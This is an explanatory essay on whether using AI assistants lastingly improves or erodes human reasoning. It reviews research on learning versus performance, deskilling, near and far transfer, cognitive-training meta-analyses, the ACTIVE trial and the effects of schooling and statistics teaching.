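# Does working with AI assistants lastingly improve or erode human reasoning?

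## What the question asks and how it can be tested

AI assistants are computer programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions, draft text, write code and work through problems on request. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey, taken less than two years after ChatGPT came out, in which about 39% of working-age adults said they used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only about half that share of people after three years on the market. Teachers, employers and psychologists now argue about whether using AI assistants makes people think better or worse.

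Much of the argument confuses assisted performance with unaided performance. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the AI is available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does it without the AI, either right after using it or after a delay. Someone can write far better reports with an assistant and be no better than before at writing them on their own.

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) introduced the standard terms for this distinction. Effects *with* a technology are those that occur while a person is using it, and effects *of* a technology are those that appear later, when the person works alone. In the paper's example, a skilled user calculates better with an abacus in hand (an effect with it) and may also come to calculate better without one, having absorbed its procedures (an effect of it). Neither effect implies the other.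 The paper points out that the pencil, the slide rule and the word processor may all improve people's work without making anyone better at remembering, calculating or writing in their absence.

The distinction also gives two definitions of ability. Salomon and colleagues called them the systemic view, in which ability belongs to the person and the machine together and a test should score their joint product, and the analytic view, in which ability belongs to the person and a test should score the thinking that person contributes. They objected that, under the systemic view, a novice doctor with a good enough diagnostic program may end up doing little more than entering data while the joint score looks excellent. They thought education had to consider the person's own ability as well, partly because people face so many questions with no machine to help. One of their examples was a writer wondering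 what readers will think of an argument. A chatbot will now answer that question, so this part of their case is weaker than it was in 1991.

Effects of a technology are also much harder to measure than effects with it. Once everyone uses a tool, researchers have no comparison group, and the tool's spread coincides with schooling and other social changes. Salomon and colleagues cite one rare exception. Many of the Vai of Liberia learn their own script outside school, so the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole could study literacy apart from schooling. They found no general effect on thinking among ordinary users of the script, but warned against reading too much into this because the Vai used writing for only a few purposes. New technologies are easier to test while most people have not yet used them, and for AI assistants that period is ending. Researchers can still randomly assign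 people to do a particular task with or without AI, but people who have never used it are getting hard to find.

### Good practice can hide poor learning

Research on learning gives strong reasons not to judge lasting effects by whether people improve while working with the assistant. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as the temporary changes observable during practice or just after it, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use. Their review collects decades of experiments in which one changed without the other.

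In one study, people learned to find the volumes of four differently shaped solids. One group did all the problems on one shape before moving to the next, while the other got the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later. The British postal service got a similar result when it trained staff in a new system of typing postcodes. Workers who packed their practice into fewer days reached any given skill level in fewer days but retained the skill less well than colleagues who spread their practice out.

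Learning can also occur without an improvement in performance. Rats that wandered a maze for ten days without reward kept making many errors. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there from the start. Practice scores alone therefore don't prove whether someone is learning.

None of these experiments involved a helper that supplies answers, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of AI. They do show that conditions that make practice easier can weaken what learners retain, and an AI assistant makes practice easier than any reordering of geometry problems could. The same pattern has appeared with AI at least once. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which an unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored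 17% lower on the exam.

Surveys that ask users whether AI has improved or worsened their thinking measure how the work feels to them, and are not a reliable test of whether their reasoning has changed. Soderstrom and Bjork report that learners often judge how much they have learned by how well they perform in practice, which can lead them to prefer less effective ways of practising.

### Offloading, deskilling and never-skilling

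Cognitive offloading means using a tool, such as a shopping list or satellite navigation, to reduce the mental work a task requires. It may or may not harm the person who does it. According to the research that Margondai and colleagues summarise, offloading improves performance on the task at hand but reduces unaided memory and skill for whatever the person handed over. People also often decide to offload because of mistaken beliefs about their own abilities. Few people mind forgetting a shopping list, but AI raises more concern because it lets people hand over composing an argument as well.

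Two kinds of harm might follow. Deskilling is losing a skill because a tool now does the work. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Both terms are used mostly in medicine. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* also uses "upskilling inhibition" for having fewer opportunities to acquire skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds mis-skilling, or learning bad habits of judgement from unchecked, faulty AI output. It also notes that expertise is uneven. A doctor with decades of practice may be close to a beginner on a rare condition, and so could lose one skill while failing to form another.

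Deskilling and never-skilling require different tests. To detect deskilling, researchers need a measurement of the same people from before the tool arrived. People who never developed the skill have no such earlier level to measure, so the only useful comparison is with learners who trained without the tool. A trainee who has used AI from the first day may improve every month and still be far less skilled than ordinary training would have made them.

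### Near and far transfer

Pan and Bjork (2020) distinguish retention, which is keeping a skill over weeks, months or years, from transfer, which is being able to use it elsewhere. Transfer is near when the new tasks closely resemble the one practised, and far when they share little with it, as when chess lessons are supposed to improve reasoning in general.

*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) describes how far learning transfers along nine dimensions, six for the setting and three for what the person carries over. Suppose a man takes an evening class on household budgets and learns to compare two phone contracts by adding up every payment over two years. If he does the same with a third contract in next week's class, that is near transfer. It is far transfer if, five years later, a salesman is in his kitchen praising a heat pump, his wife is keen, and the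 man thinks to ask what it will cost to run and repair over its lifetime. All six dimensions of the setting have changed: the knowledge domain from phones to heating, the physical context from a classroom to a kitchen, the temporal context from a week to five years, the functional context from an exercise to a purchase, the social context from solitary work to a three-way conversation, and the modality from print to speech.

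The other dimensions concern the man himself. He may have learned a fixed calculation or a general principle. He may have become faster, more accurate, or inclined to tackle the problem differently. The demand on his memory depends on whether anyone reminds him that the method applies. Without a reminder, he may never think to do the calculation for the heat pump, even if he is able to.

Barnett and Ceci used the scheme to explain why a century of argument over far transfer had settled so little. They argued that researchers were comparing "apples and oranges" and that a single effect size for far transfer was misguided. The same problem applies to studies of AI, where a test on an unfamiliar subject, taken the same afternoon on the same computer, measures far transfer in subject matter but near transfer in several other respects.

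### How large is an effect?

An effect size is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the average. Researchers write it as *d*, *g* or SMD (standardised mean difference). Suppose untrained people average 60 points on a test with an SD of 10, and trained people average 62.7. The effect size is (62.7 − 60) / 10 = 0.27 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the median trained person scores higher than about 61% of untrained people. With an effect of −0.27 SD, that figure would be about 39%.

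An effect of this size can matter a good deal across a school system even if it is too small to notice in any one pupil. A randomly chosen trained person will outscore a randomly chosen untrained person about 58 times in 100. The effect size in SDs also depends on how much the test-takers differ from one another. In a more uniform group, with an SD of 5, the same 2.7 points would be 0.54 SD, so effect sizes from mixed school classes and from hand-picked professionals are not directly comparable.

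### Four measurements of one user

Nadia and Omar are hypothetical trainees at a city council who check research reports for reasoning errors, such as a claim, made without looking at a comparison group, that a programme worked. For three months, Nadia works with an AI assistant and Omar works without one. At the start, each finds 10 of the 20 errors in a test set. Every later test uses new material.

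| Test | Nadia | Omar | Claim that such a result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, Nadia with AI | 17 | 13 | AI raises assisted performance |
| Reports, both without AI, at once | 12 | 13 | Working with AI taught her something, but slightly less than working alone taught him |
| Reports, both without AI, six weeks later | 11 | 13 | The difference in skill lasts at least six weeks |
| An unfamiliar kind of problem, both without AI, six weeks later | 9 | 9 | No sign that reasoning in general has changed |

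Most commercial evaluations report only the gain of 17. That gain is real, and the council may reasonably want it, but it doesn't show what Nadia can do on her own.

Nadia scored 12 without the assistant, two points higher than at the start, so her skill grew while she used AI. She also improved less than Omar, so AI use reduced how much she learned. Both statements are true, because the first compares her with her earlier self and the second compares her with Omar. Many disagreements about AI and skill come from using different comparisons in this way. If the gap between Nadia and Omar is real, it is a mild case of never-skilling rather than deskilling, because she never had the skill that he now has.

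Showing that an effect is *lasting* requires the test six weeks later, because the immediate test may pick up a temporary state, such as fatigue or the awkwardness of working without a familiar tool. The later test measures the effect of continued use if Nadia keeps using the assistant in the meantime, and how well she retains what she learned if she stops. Delayed tests are the scarcest kind of evidence. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) identifies long-term studies, particularly of adults and professionals, as a large gap in the research.

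Testing a claim about *reasoning* requires an unfamiliar problem. Nadia and Omar might have to weigh the conflicting accounts of a landlord and two tenants, which calls for judging evidence but involves no research reports. Without such a test, a gain or loss on reports shows only a change in how well someone checks reports. Salomon, in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, described what a technology may leave behind as "durable and generalizable", so the effect he had in mind must both last and extend to other problems. Even if Nadia and Omar scored equally on one dispute, Nadia's reasoning might have changed in ways that this problem does not test. Several unfamiliar problems, some more similar to checking reports than others, would make a better test.

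A trial would randomly assign hundreds of people to work with AI or alone and compare the groups' average scores, because a comparison of two people proves nothing. If the standard deviation (SD) on the report test were 4 points and the AI group averaged 2 points lower after six weeks, the effect would be −0.5 SD. The median AI user would then score at about the 31st percentile of those who worked alone.

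There are four main positions on what such trials will find and which scores matter. Some psychologists hold, based largely on meta-analyses of cognitive training, that practice of any kind barely changes general reasoning. They would expect Nadia and Omar to do equally well on the tenants' dispute, however their ability to check reports had changed. Others think that AI builds ability because it shows people good work and explains it when they need it. They would expect Nadia to do better than Omar on reports even without the assistant. Those who think that AI erodes ability would expect her to do worse, because people lose skills they stop using and never form skills they never had to use. The fourth position is that only the joint performance of person and assistant matters. It draws on the idea, which Perkins (1993) took up, that human thinking extends over other people, symbols and tools.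 On this view, the 17 is the important score, and the 11 matters only if the assistant is likely to be missing or wrong.

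## The view that general reasoning hardly responds to training

The view that practice barely changes general reasoning goes back to the common elements theory, which the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901. According to the theory, practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) gives everyday examples: someone who knows Samsung phones can soon use an iPhone, and someone who can cook spaghetti Bolognese has a head start on chicken pasta. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) adds that learning analytic geometry should help a student with calculus because the subjects overlap, but that there is no clear reason why learning Latin sentence structure should help.

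The theory's weak point is the word "element", because anyone can explain a success afterwards by finding something the two tasks had in common. The theory makes a prediction only if researchers classify the tasks before they see the results. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, a later review of the field, accept that some cases are ambiguous but think most are easy to classify. Their example is the n-back task, in which a person watches a stream of items and responds when the current one matches the one shown *n* steps earlier. Both sides agree that going from two steps back to three is near transfer and that going from the n-back task to an IQ test is far transfer.

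### Why chess masters are good at chess

Research on expertise gives a reason why skill might not transfer to other fields. A chess master knows tens of thousands of "chunks", or meaningful arrangements of pieces, which help greatly in chess but not in judging a mortgage or a medical claim. If skill consists largely of such patterns, someone who becomes much better at chess has learned little that helps elsewhere.

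Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, and stronger players tend to score higher than weaker ones. Sala and Gobet describe similar findings for musicians. But clever people may be more likely to take up chess or an instrument and to keep at it, so these comparisons can't show that either activity makes people cleverer.

Supporters of cognitive training have a serious hypothesis, which is that practice could improve performance on many tasks by strengthening the general capacities they share. Chess, for example, relies heavily on working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind for a short time, and on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is arguably a common elements argument too, with working memory as an element that nearly all difficult tasks share. The hypothesis became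 popular after Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that people who trained on a working-memory task later did better on Raven's Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. The disagreement is about whether training enlarges a general capacity or only teaches people how to do the exercises.

Sala and Gobet averaged the results of experiments on children and young adolescents. Children who had music lessons gained 0.25 SD more on cognitive and school tests than children who did nothing special, and those who trained their working memory gained 0.18 SD more. The differences were only 0.03 and 0.05 SD when the control group did some other activity. Children who have just finished an exciting new programme may expect to do better and try harder on the final test. A comparison with children who got no programme counts that extra effort as a benefit of the training.

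### How Sala and colleagues measured transfer

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which are mostly the larger ones. Sala and colleagues combined 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples, 1,555 effect sizes and 21,968 participants. They included only studies that had a control group, tested people before and after the training, and used objective tests. They excluded samples in which people had chosen the training themselves.

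For each result they calculated an effect size known as Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (trained group's gain − control group's gain) / SD × (1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9))

The SD is the spread of scores before training, and *N* is the number of participants. The last term slightly reduces the result, because small samples exaggerate effect sizes a little. Suppose 20 people train and rise from 20 to 23 points on a reasoning test, while 20 others rise from 20 to 22 only because they have seen such a test before. If the SD is 4 points, then *g* = (3 − 2) / 4 × (1 − 3/151), or about 0.25 SD. Measuring only the trained group would have given a result about three times as large.

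Sala and colleagues ran every analysis twice, once with all the studies and once with only those that had an active control group. To count as active, a control group had to do something engaging and mentally demanding, such as searching for targets on a screen. Watching videos or filling in questionnaires did not qualify. They made one exception, accepting exercise alone as the control activity in studies of exergames, which combine physical exercise with cognitive games.

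### Small trials and large effects

The typical group in these studies had only about 20 people, too few to reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.9 SD. Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With 20 people per group, the standard error of an effect size (its typical chance error) is about √(2/20) = 0.32 SD. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the observed effect must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.62 SD. For a study to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.32 ≈ 0.9 SD.

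Sala and colleagues find it hard to believe that a short course could raise fluid intelligence by nearly one SD, and regard 0.3 SD as more realistic. Detecting an effect of that size with the same reliability takes about 175 people per group (2 × (2.8 / 0.3)²), and almost no study in the field was that large.

Low power also inflates the effects that do reach significance. If the true effect is 0.3 SD, a trial with 20 people per group will detect it only about 15% of the time, and the estimate will then be at least 0.62 SD, more than double the true effect. If the true effect is zero, some small trials will still find large benefits by chance. The impressive early results were therefore roughly what one would expect from small trials of training that did little or nothing.

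### Correcting for publication bias

Averaging many small trials would solve this problem if researchers published all of them. But journals prefer positive results, so the average of the published studies is too high. Sala and colleagues corrected for this mainly with a pair of methods called PET-PEESE.

The methods use a pattern that publication bias leaves in the data. A large study is likely to be published whatever it finds, whereas a small one may be published only if it finds a large effect, so the less precise studies will show larger effects on average. PET (precision-effect test) plots each study's effect against its standard error, fits a line, and extends it to a standard error of zero. The value there estimates what an infinitely large study would find. PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error) does the same with the square of the standard error. Researchers usually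 check with PET whether there is any effect and, if there is, estimate its size with PEESE.

Applying these corrections takes some judgement. For working-memory training in older adults, the average gain on other memory tests was 0.26 SD after Sala and colleagues dropped one outlying study. The corrected figure was 0.05 using PET and 0.16 using PEESE. They chose 0.16, partly because the largest studies had found about 0.15. For the effect of action video games on general cognitive tests, PET gave −0.42, which would mean that the games seriously impair people's thinking. They rejected that figure and instead used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing and adds them in. They chose the trim-and-fill result closest to zero, −0.01.

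They admit that such choices are partly arbitrary, and their general rule of taking the estimate nearest zero when PET detects no effect favours their conclusion. But the result depends much more on the choice of control group than on PET-PEESE, because with active control groups only, the average far-transfer effect was already down to 0.04 SD before any correction for publication bias.

### Near transfer survives and far transfer doesn't

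Working-memory training improved people's scores on other memory tests by 0.30 SD on average. The gain was 0.19 SD when the comparison used active control groups and was corrected for publication bias. Far transfer, measured by tests of reasoning, language, processing speed and school subjects, was 0.12 SD before these adjustments and 0.00 after them.

| Training and participants | Far transfer, all studies (SD) | Active controls only (SD) | Active controls, corrected for publication bias (SD) | Samples with active controls |
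|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 12 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 27 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 16 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 25 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 4 |
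| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 18 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 8 |

The chess figure comes from only three samples with active controls, so it is weak evidence on its own. When Sala and colleagues pooled all 134 samples with active controls, the uncorrected average was 0.03 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. Even an effect at the top of that interval would move the median person only to about the 53rd percentile.

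The contrast between the two kinds of transfer is the best evidence for the sceptical position. Working memory correlates highly with fluid reasoning, so if training had enlarged people's working memory, their reasoning should have improved too, but only their scores on memory tests rose. Sala and colleagues conclude that people had probably become better at one family of tests, though they think the question deserves more research.

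Sala and colleagues also asked whether some programmes work better than others. In the column for all studies, music has a higher average effect (0.19) than action games (0.08). But each meta-analysis covers a limited number of people, so the ten averages would differ somewhat even if all ten programmes had the same true effect. This chance variation is called second-order sampling error. The researchers calculated that it should produce a variance of 0.00235 among the averages. The observed variance was 0.00129, so chance is enough to explain all the differences.

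Near transfer, by contrast, differed among the four groups who trained their working memory. Chance accounted for only a quarter of the variance in their average gains, which was 0.01116. Children without learning disabilities gained more than adults did.

The method can miss small differences. A chance variance of 0.00235 means each average is typically off by about 0.05 SD, so a programme that was truly better than the rest by that amount could easily go unnoticed, though one that raised reasoning by 0.3 SD should have stood out.

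### Replies from supporters of cognitive training

In a 2019 paper on improving the field's methods, 48 researchers led by Green argued that each training programme is different and will therefore have its own pattern of effects, and that inconsistent methods make studies hard to compare. On this view, an average effect across chess, music and memory games means little. Barnett and Ceci had objected to a single effect size for far transfer for similar reasons.

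Gobet and Sala reply that one has to show that results really differ before explaining why they do. They borrow an example from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, in which a computer simulated 30 studies of whether satisfied employees are more committed to their organisations. All the results were generated from one true correlation of 0.33, with an average of 40 people per study, yet the correlations ran from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 were significant. The studies were also assigned at random to large or small organisations, and 83% of those in large organisations found the link, compared with half of those in small ones. It would be easy to write a theory to explain this difference, although it arose by chance.

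This is a good answer to the claim that the literature is "mixed". It also partly answers Barnett and Ceci, because when results differ no more than chance would predict, averaging them loses little. But it covers only the programmes in the analysis, and a new programme could still produce different results.

Au and colleagues reported in 2020 that active and passive control groups perform about equally well, which would mean that strict controls don't explain why the effects vanish. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis counted some of the same studies more than once, mixed near with far transfer, and accepted undemanding filler tasks as active controls. They cite a laboratory in Padua that ran more than ten studies of one working-memory programme for older adults and nearly always found medium to large benefits, even on far-transfer tests. Its control groups often filled in biographical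 questionnaires. When other researchers compared the same programme with a demanding visual search task, they found small near transfer and no far transfer. Gobet and Sala found no sign that expectation inflates results for video games, and they estimate that it inflates those for working-memory training by no more than 0.15 to 0.20 SD.

Supporters also argue that some people may benefit even if the average effect is zero. Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2011 that those who improved most on the training task also improved most on the reasoning test. That can happen without any transfer, because a participant who was tired on the first day and well rested on the last will improve on both. Others have found that people with low initial scores gain the most, but some of those people scored low through bad luck and would do better next time even without training. Only a comparison with similar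 people in a control group can show whether the training helped.

Gobet and Sala go further and call the idea absurd. If the average effect is zero and some people gain, they argue, then the training must harm others, and they see no reason why it would. This argument works only if the average is exactly zero. If one person in ten gained 0.3 SD and the others gained nothing, the average would be 0.03 SD, which is the figure Sala and colleagues obtained with active controls before correcting for publication bias. Their data can't rule out such a minority. Supporters would still have to identify these people in advance and show in a controlled trial that they benefit.

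### The dispute over music

Music is the most plausible exception, but Sala and Gobet (2020) concluded that music lessons do not improve children's thinking outside music. Their paper, *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, combined 54 studies with 6,984 participants and found an average benefit of 0.18 SD on cognitive and academic tests. In the studies with active control groups, the benefit was 0.06 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

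In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reran the analysis with the same data and computer program but came to a different conclusion. Their main objection is that some control groups had an unfair advantage. In several studies the control children practised recognising and manipulating speech sounds, and the researchers then tested both groups on speech sounds. This tested near transfer for the control children but far transfer for the children who had learned music, so equal results could even count in favour of music.

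Bigand and Tillmann removed the 21 most lopsided comparisons, then the studies that had not tested children beforehand, and then seven results that had unusually strong effects on the average. The remaining results showed an average benefit of music of 0.23 SD. They also found that an earlier conclusion, that the benefit disappears in randomised studies without active controls, depended on removing five influential results when the program had flagged nine.

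The complaint about control groups is fair, and it also applies to some of the music studies in the 2019 analysis. The figure of 0.23 SD pools studies with active and passive control groups, so part of it may be due to expectation. Bigand and Tillmann reply that the type of control group made no significant difference in their data, but their *p*-value of 0.16 doesn't rule out a difference. Two other recent meta-analyses found similar benefits, of 0.26 and 0.28 SD.

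Researchers disagree partly because they select different results. One of those other meta-analyses took six effect sizes between 0.37 and 0.78 SD from a single 1999 study, from which Sala and Gobet had used one of 0.19. Because researchers have so much choice, neither side has settled whether music training has a small general benefit. If it does, Bigand and Tillmann have found one modest exception, and the results for working memory, chess and video games don't change.

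### Short programmes with early tests

Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant in human cognition", but they concede that their findings strictly apply only to the programmes and populations they examined. Those programmes lasted weeks or months. They argue that a few weeks of training can hardly do much for general ability if years of school do only a little. The argument is reasonable, but if school has even a small effect, general ability isn't completely fixed.

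The training was also narrow. Participants remembered sequences, played games or learned an instrument, which was meant to improve a general capacity as a by-product. Hardly any were taught how to reason, for instance how to check whether a claim rests on a proper comparison, so these results are poor evidence against teaching reasoning directly.

Almost every result in the analysis also comes from a test taken immediately after the training. Sala and colleagues left out later follow-ups because there were too few. Their absence matters less for far transfer, because most benefits fade and an immediate test has a good chance of detecting them, although a benefit could in principle emerge later. It matters more for near transfer, because an immediate gain of 0.19 SD might be gone within a month.

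### The ACTIVE trial after 20 years

The largest trial of cognitive training, ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), has long follow-ups. It enrolled 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. The researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group that received no training. Each course had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. From those who completed at least eight sessions, the researchers randomly chose some to receive booster sessions about one and three years later.

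The memory course taught techniques for remembering, and the reasoning course taught people to solve problems with a serial pattern. The speed course was a computer exercise. According to NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), a statement from the US health agency that funded the trial, participants had to identify an object in the centre of the screen while detecting a target near the edge. The images appeared more briefly as people improved.

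In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) matched 2,021 of the participants to their records in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Over 20 years, doctors diagnosed dementia in 239 of the 491 people in the control group (49%) and 105 of the 264 who had received speed training and been selected for boosters (40%). After adjustment for differences such as age and health, the booster group received diagnoses at about three-quarters of the control group's rate (hazard ratio 0.75). Speed training without boosters made no difference (hazard ratio 1.01), and neither memory nor reasoning training had a significant effect.

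Many people will read this as far transfer, since a few hours of spotting objects on a screen seem to have protected people's minds for two decades. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, a paper from another trial of such exercises, had already described ACTIVE's earlier results as strong evidence of benefits beyond the trained task, including fewer at-fault car crashes. But the earlier dementia result only just reached statistical significance. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* gives the ten-year hazard ratio for speed training as 0.71, with a *p*-value of 0.049, where the usual limit is 0.05.

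The 20-year result has its own problems, which Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician at University College London, described in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*. In the straightforward randomised comparisons, none of the three whole training groups differed significantly from the control group. The hazard ratios were 0.85 for memory, 0.87 for speed and 0.88 for reasoning. The significant result came from splitting each training group into people with and without boosters, which gave six comparisons. Leurent also noted that the booster groups included only people who had managed at least eight sessions, while the control group included everyone, even those too ill to have done so.

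Coe and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. If there were no real effects, six independent comparisons would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁶). These six share a control group, so the exact figure differs, but the risk of a false positive is still raised. The confidence interval for the speed group with boosters, 0.59 to 0.95, implies a *p*-value of about 0.02, which misses the threshold of about 0.008 (0.05 / 6) set by a standard correction for six comparisons.

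Coe and colleagues have a partial defence. The trial's design included boosters from the start, although the plan they registered for this analysis left them out, which they describe as a mistake. They also compared people randomly chosen for speed boosters with eligible people who were not chosen, which avoids the problem of unlike groups. This is the fairest test of the boosters, and its result was borderline, with a hazard ratio of 0.81 (confidence interval 0.66 to 1.00). One of the researchers, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the speed training software.

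It is also doubtful that speed training did better than reasoning training. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026) reports the researchers' explanations for the difference, such as that only the speed exercise adapted to each person's level. But the hazard ratio for reasoning training with boosters was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04, which overlaps almost completely with the interval for speed training with boosters. The speed result was just statistically significant and the reasoning result narrowly missed, which is little reason to think the two kinds of training had different effects.

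In the ACTIVE trial, 74% of the people who trained in reasoning had reliably improved at it immediately after the course, and ten years later the group still did better on such problems than people without the training. So near transfer can last a decade after a course of about 12 hours, with a few booster sessions for some. After ten years, all the trained groups also reported less difficulty with everyday activities than the control group, but these were self-reports, and the control group had received no attention. In *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (2019), two of the trial's researchers and a colleague (Gross, Rebok and Boot) acknowledged that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or to everyday functioning.

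## Teaching that has improved reasoning beyond the lesson

Schools, statistics courses and a few short programmes teach ways of thinking directly, which most cognitive training does not. Several have improved how people reason about problems the lessons didn't cover. The hope that AI tutors will make people better thinkers rests largely on these results.

### A year of school and a few IQ points

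People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but cleverer children also tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies that try to separate these two explanations. Their 142 effect sizes cover 615,812 people, and they estimate that an extra year of education adds roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. IQ tests have an SD of 15, so that is about 0.07 to 0.33 SD. The estimate depends heavily on the method:

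| Method | Who is compared | IQ points per year | Average age at the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-entry cut-off | Children born just before and just after the date that decides when they start school | 5.23 | 10 |
| Change in the law | People who had to stay in school longer and people who did not | 2.06 | 48 |
| Earlier test score | People with similar early scores but different amounts of education | 1.20 | 63 |

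Children born a few days apart can be a school year apart, which lets researchers separate the effect of schooling from the effect of age. An Israeli study of more than 12,000 children found that a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age.

Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas, which created a natural experiment. Young men took an intelligence test when they entered military service, and a study of their scores estimated that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points. Researchers calculate this by comparing men who were subject to the reform with men who weren't, and dividing the difference in average IQ by the difference in average years of schooling. For example, if the reform added only half a year of schooling on average, because many boys would have stayed on anyway, and raised the average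 score by 1.85 points, the effect would be 1.85 / 0.5 = 3.7 points per year. The calculation assumes that the reform affected IQ only by keeping boys in school longer.

Studies that adjust for an earlier test score provide the weakest evidence, because one test measures ability imprecisely. Suppose two children both score 100, but one had a bad day and would usually score higher. That child is more likely to go to university and more likely to score well at age 60, even if university does nothing for intelligence. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, a critique of this method, finds a smaller effect of higher education after allowing for this measurement error.

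The table doesn't establish that early schooling does four times as much good as university, because the children took their tests while still at school, and 38 of the 86 results came from tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic. The adults took their tests decades later. Some benefit seems to last for decades. When Britain raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, the extra year improved men's scores on some memory and planning tests by about half an SD at around age 70. That is far above the average in the table, so the true effect is probably smaller.

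Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, asked which mental abilities schooling improves. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, or general intelligence. The researchers had childhood IQ scores for most of a group of 1,091 Scots, who took ten tests at about 70. They compared three statistical models, in which education raised *g*, raised both *g* and some individual skills, or raised individual skills only. The third model fitted best, but by a modest margin, and in one alternative analysis it fitted barely better than the second. An earlier benefit to *g* might also have faded by age 70.

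In the best model, education was linked to individual skills on seven of the ten tests, including one of matrix reasoning, which measures fluid intelligence. The other three tests all required people to hold a sequence in mind, such as repeating digits backwards. Schooling may therefore have improved reasoning without enlarging working memory.

### Teaching one statistical rule

A year of school includes too much to tell which part helps. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught a single rule, the law of large numbers: the larger a random sample, the better it represents its population. In their full lesson, which took about 25 minutes, people read an explanation, watched the experimenter draw samples of coloured gumballs from an urn, and studied three worked examples.

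In one example, Susan hires dancers for a ballet company. Each year two or three seem brilliant at their auditions, but most of them turn out to be only somewhat better than the rest. Susan thinks success frightens them. According to the worked answer, an audition is a small sample of what a dancer can do. Many who seemed brilliant were having a lucky day, so they look more ordinary once Susan sees more of their dancing.

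The test that followed included a problem about Janice, the head nurse in a home for the aged. Some of her new nurses seem unusually warm in their first few days but end up not much more caring than the others. Janice thinks they build a shell to protect themselves. Susan's lesson applies because a few days is a small sample of a nurse's behaviour, though the problem doesn't mention chance or samples.

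Among 347 adults and high-school students, those given the full lesson used statistical reasoning in 64% of their answers, compared with 42% for those without training. People given only the explanation did so in 56% of their answers, and people given only the examples in 54%. The proportion of statistical answers that used the rule correctly also rose, from 54% to 71%. All the examples concerned fairly objective matters, such as performance at work, yet people improved just as much on subjective ones, such as a nurse's warmth. But training also raised the share of people who wrongly complained that a sample was too small, from 10% to about 16% on three problems where it was large enough.

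People took this test right after the lesson, and the instructions told them that the law of large numbers might help. A group that got the hint and a one-sentence definition scored only 44%, so the hint did little by itself. But the hint may have spared the trained groups the hardest step, thinking of the rule unprompted.

Fong and colleagues therefore disguised a later test as a telephone survey about sport. An interviewer called 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week and half in the last. She asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year, the best newcomer, usually does worse in his second season. In the first week 16% gave a statistical explanation, and in the last week 37% did. The share giving statistical answers to a question about early-season batting averages also rose, from 50% to 70%, but answers to two other questions didn't improve, and the researchers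 could not explain why. They had no comparison group taking a different course, so something else that term may have contributed. Still, this is much better evidence than the laboratory test, because no student voiced any suspicion that the survey was connected to statistics.

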